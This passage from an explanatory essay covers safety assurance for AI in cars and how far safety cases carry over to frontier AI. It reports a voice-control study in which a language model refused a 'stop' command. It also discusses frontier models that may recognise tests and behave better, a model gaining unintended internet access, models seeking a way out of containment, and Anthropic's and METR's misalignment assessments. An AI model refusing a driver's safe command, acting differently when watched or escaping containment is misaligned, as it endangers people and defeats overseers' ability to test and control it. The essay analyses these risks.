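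The extra detail requires more data. To show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 in each of eight situations, engineers would need about 240,000 successes in total. The method also assumes that failures within a situation behave like independent trials at a steady rate, so neighbouring frames are still a problem. Someone also has to choose the situations. If low sun blinds the camera and nobody has listed it, the estimates will still mix good and bad conditions.

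Statistical methods can also account for some errors being worse than others. Suppose a car combines two detectors, and missing a pedestrian is 100 times as bad as braking needlessly. To minimize average harm, the car should brake whenever the probability of a pedestrian, given both outputs, exceeds 1 in 101. But if the detectors rarely disagree, engineers have few examples for estimating that probability when they do. *The Statistical Assessment of Bayes-"sub"optimal Binary Machine Learning Classifier Risk* (Salako, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) develops ways to estimate how far such combinations fall short of the best possible one, and tests them on pneumonia diagnosis and on finding defects in concrete. Combinations that used "smoothed" estimates consistently had the lowest risk and the tightest bounds, especially when one kind of error was much worse than the other.

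### What can engineers prove?

Formal verification avoids sampling, but it works only for properties that someone can state. For a pedestrian detector, a typical property is that no change smaller than a certain size to a given picture will alter the answer. A proof covers every such change to that picture, but it doesn't show that the detector will recognize the next pedestrian, whose picture is quite different. Collision avoidance suits formal methods better because its inputs are quantities such as height and speed, which engineers can write rules about.

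The proofs are also slow. Many networks use units that output zero whenever their input is negative. If small changes to a picture can switch a unit between zero and a positive output, the verifier may have to consider both cases, and 40 such units allow up to a trillion combinations. *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* describes a way to train networks so that fewer units switch. Its tests used standard collections of small images, which are much simpler than a car's video feed.

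Developers can also train a network to satisfy a property. If the estimated distance to a pedestrian must lie between 0 and 80 metres, they add a penalty that grows the further the estimate falls outside that range, search for the inputs that break the rule most badly, and train on those. This makes violations rarer, but the developers still need a separate proof that none remain.

A finished network's answers may also change slightly when engineers move it from the developers' computers to the smaller one in the vehicle, which may round numbers more coarsely or add them in another order. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) shows how to allow for these differences. Suppose a distance estimate may be wrong by at most 1 metre, and the trained network's worst error on the test data is 0.8 metres. If the installed version never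 differs from the original by more than 0.2 metres on those data, it also meets the limit.

In yes-or-no detection, rounding can reverse close decisions. If it can shift each score by 0.01, it can reverse a decision when the scores for "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian" are less than 0.02 apart. Valot and colleagues tried the approach on several industrial cases and found that installed models could keep the required properties even at lower numerical precision. Engineers can then apply their earlier evidence to the model in the vehicle, but the approach cannot strengthen that evidence. Valot and the same four colleagues also presented *Formal Target Aware Training of Machine Learning Models* at the SafeComp conference in 2026.

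### Putting the component in a cage

A *runtime monitor* is a separate mechanism that checks a component in operation and triggers a safe response when the component leaves set limits. Engineers often call the monitor a safety cage if it can block or correct the component's output. The idea predates the current interest in AI. In the Simplex architecture, for example, a high-performance controller that is not fully trusted runs beside a simpler, verified one that can take over.

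*A Safety Cage for Reliable GNSS and AI-based PNT*, by Gomez, Griggio and colleagues for the 2026 conference, describes a safety cage built for a system that estimates a car's position from two sources. One source uses satellite signals, which tunnels and tall buildings can block. The other uses neural networks to match features between camera images and infer how the car has moved, and small errors in those estimates add up over time. The cage blocks a source completely if it breaches a hard limit, for instance when a camera image has frozen for two seconds. Otherwise, the cage gives each source a weight between 0 and 1, and a conventional filter combines the two. The camera source's weight is the lowest of three scores, so one bad sign, such as a sudden fall in the number of visible features, is enough to reduce it.

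The team ran 360 simulated drives, each with one injected fault in the satellite receiver or the cameras. For each drive, they calculated the root-mean-square position error, which gives large errors heavy weight.

| Set-up | Error in the median drive | Error in the worst drive |
|---|---|---|
| Safety cage | 4.9 m | 84 m |
| Both sources, fixed weights | 6.1 m | 660 m |
| Cameras only | 16.2 m | 1,094 m |
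| Satellites only | 20.1 m | 3,140 m |

The cage clearly limited the worst failures. In the median drive, most of the improvement came from having two sources, since fixed weights did nearly as well. The position estimate improved but is not yet safe, because an error of 4.9 metres is wider than a traffic lane. The cameras alone were usually more accurate about movement from one moment to the next.

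Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that they worked only in simulation and with a limited set of faults. They also tuned the cage on some of the scenarios they used to evaluate it, and found no established method for deciding what a monitor should check. This evidence is narrower than the claim on the project's website that the project, VAIPOSA, "successfully demonstrated" that AI can be part of a safety-critical navigation system under a verifiable supervisor.

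A pedestrian detector is harder to monitor than a positioning system or a camera feed. A monitor can check two positioning systems against each other because they estimate the same quantity, and it can easily recognise a frozen image. But when a detector misses a person in a sharp, well-lit picture, nothing about the picture looks wrong, so a monitor can catch the miss only if it has another way of finding the person.

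### Should the learned component carry the claim?

The dispute is over whether a safety case may rely on the learned component itself or must rely on a conventional mechanism around it that keeps people safe whatever the component does.

The best argument for enclosure is that it reduces the number of tests needed. Showing directly that a braking system misses fewer than 1 pedestrian in 100,000 takes about 300,000 independent successes. Engineers could instead show that the learned detector misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 and that a radar-based emergency stop misses fewer than 1 in 100, which takes about 3,300 tests in all. If the two fail independently, the combination reaches the same target, although with somewhat less confidence because both estimates have to be right. Developers can also retrain the detector without repeating the tests of the emergency stop, as long as they check that the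 two still fail independently. A 2026 SafeComp position paper by Scherlin and Watzenig calls architectural segregation "the defensible compliance path" for AI in medical machines that move.

Valot and colleagues note that EASA's guidance and the aviation industry's draft standard for learned components cover only the less critical classes of failure.

The argument for making a safety claim about the learned component itself is that the car uses a network because conventional programs cannot reliably recognise pedestrians. A cage that cannot recognise them either is too permissive to protect them or is so cautious that the car keeps stopping for harmless objects such as plastic bags. Some of the safety therefore depends on the network however the system is designed, and it is better to give the network an explicit target, as Pai does, than to leave its contribution unmeasured. Engineers can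 also collect failure data without endangering anyone by running a learned component in *shadow mode*, where it processes real traffic but controls nothing.

Enclosure is the stronger option when engineers can define the danger using quantities they can measure without the network. For example, a radar-based system can stop the car before it hits an object without identifying the object. But if a child on the kerb is about to run into the road, there may be nothing in the car's path until it is too late to brake. The car has to recognise the child and slow down beforehand, so the safety case must include a claim about the learned component for that part of the task.

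## Has this work shaped car standards, and does it carry over to frontier AI?

Four documents cover most of the safety of automated cars. ISO 26262 covers electrical and electronic faults, such as a failure in a camera's power supply. It requires manufacturers to find the hazards these faults could cause, grade them by how severe, likely and controllable the harm would be, and use stricter methods for the higher grades. ISO 21448 applies when nothing is faulty, such as when low sun hides a pedestrian from a working camera. It requires manufacturers to look for and reduce harm that comes from a function's own limits or from foreseeable misuse. UL 4600, an American standard, requires makers of autonomous vehicles to write a safety case and have it independently assessed. ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers of AI components to set safety requirements for the component and its data, and to argue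 from evidence that it meets them.

The current edition of ISO 26262 dates from 2018, and a third is in preparation. ISO 21448 became a full standard in 2022, and UL 4600 reached its third edition in 2023. ISO/PAS 8800 came out in December 2024 as a "publicly available specification", a provisional document that ISO must eventually turn into a standard or withdraw.

### How much of this came from SAFECOMP?

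WAISE's clearest link to car standards is UL 4600. At the 2019 workshop, Koopman, Ferrell, Fratrik and Wagner presented *A Safety Standard Approach for Fully Autonomous Vehicles*. They proposed that a standard should specify what a safety case must cover, without prescribing a design, and should change as experience accumulates. They described this approach as the basis of the first UL 4600 draft, and the standard was published the following year. Koopman, the standard's main author, had also sat on WAISE's first steering committee. These links do not show that anyone else at WAISE changed the standard's text.

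Simon Burton links WAISE to ISO/PAS 8800. In his 2019 WAISE paper he asked how much a test result should add to confidence in a pedestrian detector, and he was among those who led the work on the specification. He probably brought the same concerns to both, but shared authorship is weaker evidence of influence than a citation in the standard would be. Such overlap is common in this field. For example, Thor Myklebust of the Norwegian research institute SINTEF is listed as a speaker at IWASS (2026), a workshop on the safety of autonomous systems. He also sits on the committee that maintains IEC 61508, works on international documents about AI and functional safety, and is a UL 4600 stakeholder. He can carry ideas between these groups, but his membership does not show which ideas he carried.

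ISO 26262 seems to have influenced SAFECOMP's work more than that work influenced the standard. It adapts IEC 61508 to cars, so it inherits whatever the EWICS guidelines contributed to IEC 61508. Palin and Habli presented a safety case approach for cars at SAFECOMP in 2010, a year before the first edition of ISO 26262. At the 2013 conference, Birch, Rivett, Habli and colleagues pointed out that the published standard required a safety case but gave little practical help with writing or judging one, and their paper addressed that gap.

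Much of the recent work also applies existing standards. *Summary of SCSSS-25* (Karlssson, 2025) reports that at a Scandinavian workshop held within SAFECOMP in 2025, one speaker mapped the standards for AI in cars and another applied ISO 21448 to a vehicle that carries logs along forest roads. The 2026 conference included a paper by Matsuno, Ochiai and Kono on a consortium survey of how far the Japanese car industry has adopted safety standards, and a position paper by Stierand, Neurohr and Koopmann on the effects and difficulties of the UN's global technical regulation for automated driving. The UN rules may matter more than any ISO document because governments can write them into law. Myklebust's abstract for IWASS lists safety cases and monitoring of cars in service among the subjects of current and emerging regulation, including the UN's work.

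### Language models in cars

ISO/PAS 8800 works best when one company controls a component from its training data to the finished car. Carmakers that use a large language model usually buy it from an AI company and have no say over its data or training. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) examined how this affects the safety argument. One of them works at Jaguar Land Rover and the others at the University of York.

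One team tested Talk2Drive, an open-source system for controlling a car by voice. A speech recogniser transcribes the driver's words, a language model chooses a prepared script, and the script operates the car. Using a laptop and no real traffic, the team spoke 30 commands to each of four models and compared the scripts they chose with those chosen by a simple keyword rule.

| Model | Average response | Slowest response | Agreement with the keyword rule |
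|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 s | 4.6 s | 17 of 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 s | 4.5 s | 21 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 s | 5.2 s | 18 of 30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.5 s (language model alone) | 105 s | 19 of 30 |

A car at 50 km/h travels 43 metres in 3.1 seconds, so even the steadier models were too slow for anything urgent. The agreement figures are less informative, because the rule sometimes gave odd outputs. For "Please speed up", it gave a change to the left lane, and so did all four models.

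GPT-3.5 Turbo apologised and refused when told "Stop here please". During the Claude run, the speech recogniser returned nothing for "Slow down and move to the right lane", and the model moved the car left, although a conventional program could have rejected the empty command with one line of code.

Feakins and colleagues treat the refusal as a failure of value alignment, which ISO/PAS 8800 covers in only a few short sections. The specification's suggestions include stating the desired values to the system, which for a language model usually means written instructions that the model may not follow. It also suggests adversarial testing and reward modelling, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. A carmaker can do the testing, but reward modelling is expensive and mostly controlled by the company that built the model.

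The experiment shows that these failures can happen, and the team made no stronger claim about how often they do. The three newer models all obeyed the command to stop, and by late 2026 there were newer models than any of the four. The conclusion that models which reason step by step are "entirely unsuitable" for cars goes further than the evidence, which comes from one such model in one set-up and an abandoned attempt with another. The team also spoke the commands again for each run, so differences between the models partly reflect differences in transcription.

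The paper appeared at DAIES, the workshop on AI in embedded systems, according to SafeComp's *DAIES Workshop Tentative Program* (2026). Few papers in the main conference were about large models. Of the 23 full papers SafeComp listed for 2026, one was about making such models safe. In it, Geissler, Jiru and colleagues proposed five measures against obscure hazardous failure conditions in systems built on foundation models. Two of the 30 position papers had a similar aim. Kläs, Adler and colleagues discussed the practical difficulties of measuring uncertainty when general-purpose AI generates content, and Sorokos and colleagues proposed an assurance concept for language models that extract information from clinical reports. One more full paper and a third position paper were about using large models as engineering tools. None of the titles of these five papers, out of 53 in total, mentions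 catastrophic misuse or a model that deceives its developers.

### Why frontier models are harder

A voice-controlled car still has a definite purpose, but a frontier model may write a poem for one person and administer a company's servers for another. The failure probability of a learned component depends on how often each input occurs, which nobody knows for a general-purpose model. Without an operational design domain, engineers have no defined set of conditions to cover and no realistic sample of inputs to test.

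AI developers also can't start from a complete list of hazards. The reactor's engineers knew before they designed anything that pressure could burst the vessel. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers discover what a model can do after training it, and that its abilities can change again when someone fine-tunes it or connects it to new tools. A company that builds on another firm's model may also find that the model has changed without notice, which invalidates the tests it ran on the old version. Often there is no agreed right answer to test against, so developers argue that the system is no worse than whatever it replaces, though the older system may never have had a safety case.

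Test results may also reveal less about a frontier model than about a pedestrian detector. The detector responds to a picture in the same way whether an engineer or a traffic camera supplies it. A frontier model may detect signs that it is being tested, which developers call *evaluation awareness*, and behave better than it would in use, so 30,000 clean results could be evidence only about its behaviour in tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the dangers of the company's Claude models, lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

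Some people also want the model to do harm. They choose their inputs, keep trying until one works, and can share it. A failure rate of one in a million offers little protection against someone who has found an input that causes a failure.

### Can safety cases be adapted?

Some researchers think the format will survive these difficulties because it does not prescribe a particular argument. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) keep four parts of the traditional version: an argument, evidence, an objective and a stated scope. They insist that the objective be a safe enough system, and that following a standard or using the best available tests is not sufficient.

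In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) described four ways to argue that a model is safe. A developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it, that it can be trusted not to cause one, or, for very advanced systems, that credible AI advisers judge it safe. They expected developers to rely on later arguments in this list as models become more capable. They also rated sixteen more specific arguments by how soon developers could use them, how much confidence they could give, and whether they would still work for very powerful systems. No argument received the top rating on all three. Monitoring and methods that make a model reason in readable text were among the highest rated.

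Safety engineers at York welcomed the use of safety cases for frontier AI but thought that much of the original method had been left out. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that most frontier safety cases start when the model is finished. The developer tests it, finds nothing alarming and argues that it can be released. They argue that in aviation, an engine is safe because of decisions its engineers made throughout development, and firing birds at it is only one of many checks. A frontier developer would similarly ask before training whether to leave dangerous biological information out of the data, or whether a new design would make the model's reasoning harder to follow. The case would then continue through release and use until the developer retires the model.

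This criticism is fair, and acting on it would not require any new science. But the comparison with engines is imperfect, because engineers know fairly well how a thicker blade changes the chance that an engine breaks, while nobody can say with similar precision how a change in training alters the chance that a model deceives its users. Removing dangerous material from the training data has a more obvious effect, so a through-life argument is likely to be stronger about a model's knowledge than about its behavior.

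The two groups also disagree about *risk cases*, which argue that a system is dangerous. Clymer's group suggested that reviewers read one alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues reply that authorities such as the British Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. Those rejections are a weak reason to drop the idea for AI. Leveson complained that people who argue for safety stop looking for danger, and a risk case written by people with the opposite task directly addresses this.

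In 2025, Habli and colleagues proposed the BIG Argument, short for "balanced, integrated and grounded". It makes the model's safety one part of a safety case for the whole system and its setting, and it covers ethical questions, such as who bears the risk and who benefits, alongside technical ones. They intend it for both narrow AI components and systems built on frontier models.

Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology goes further in criticising model-centred work. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), he argues that safety depends on how technology, people and institutions interact, so technical fixes to a model cannot establish it. The voice-controlled car supports his argument, because a refusal that would be harmless in a chat window is dangerous when the driver has asked the car to stop. His approach is less useful when a model could do damage in thousands of settings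 at once, because no single hospital or carmaker can assess the combined risk. It still applies to the laboratory that built the model, which has its own staff, access rules and commercial pressures.

The strongest doubt about applying this work to frontier AI is whether developers can be confident enough in each part of a safety case. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to a small part of a case that a model could not help with serious cyberattacks. To be 95% confident in that part's conclusion, they had to be 99.3% confident in each of its seven components. A full case with 100 components would need about 99.95% confidence in each. Such figures are hard to justify for a judgement like "criminals will not find a new way to use this model". Car and aircraft makers can avoid part of the problem because standards such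 as ISO 26262 set how much work is enough for a given level of risk. Frontier developers have no equivalent standard and must decide for themselves.

The calculation assumes that all the components must hold and that they fail independently. A second argument for the same conclusion would help only if its errors were independent of the first's, which is as hard to show here as it was for two shutdown channels. A model can be safe even when the argument for its safety is flawed, so a 5% doubt about the argument does not mean a 5% chance of disaster.

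Barrett and colleagues still recommend Assurance 2.0, because looking for defeaters improves a case even when the final number isn't credible. They also propose having language models play a panel of experts who estimate the probabilities. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but models trained on similar data may all make the same mistake. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, is more sceptical. Feakins and colleagues report that he thinks safety cases make developers reason worse, and that he would rather developers concentrated on collecting evidence.

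### What developers have done so far

OpenAI has moved towards the York position on timing. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, it wrote that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model misbehaves. When it published this, OpenAI was partway through an eleven-day pause in training its most capable models, after one of them had gained limited access to the internet.

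OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power. It had introduced them by November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, along with one review before staff can use a research model and another before release. The same document describes sealed environments for research models and a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These measures resemble the safety cage around a learned component, except that a frontier model may be able to look for a way out. OpenAI has its strongest models test the containment continually.

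Anthropic's August report is closer to a worked example. Its section on misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, rests on eight claims, each with supporting arguments. One claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. Another is that the company's list of threats is sufficient, which in safety engineering terms is a claim that the hazard analysis is complete. Anthropic expresses its confidence in words such as "unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely" rather than percentages.

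The claim that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment is "very unlikely" draws on four arguments: experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned, how the new models were trained, and direct tests of their behaviour. This structure could escape Barrett's arithmetic, because several modest arguments can add up to a strong one. But the four may not be independent. If models can recognise tests, both the direct tests and the reassuring record of earlier models could be weaker evidence.

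METR, which evaluates frontier models, reviewed that section in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing. Outside reviewers like these partly answer Leveson's objection, since they have less reason than the developer to want the case to succeed.

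The safety argument relied mainly on what Clymer's group called the argument from inability, which weakens whenever a developer trains a more capable model. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November after METR had much fuller access to the company's data, suggests that the argument may already be weakening. METR again judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research.
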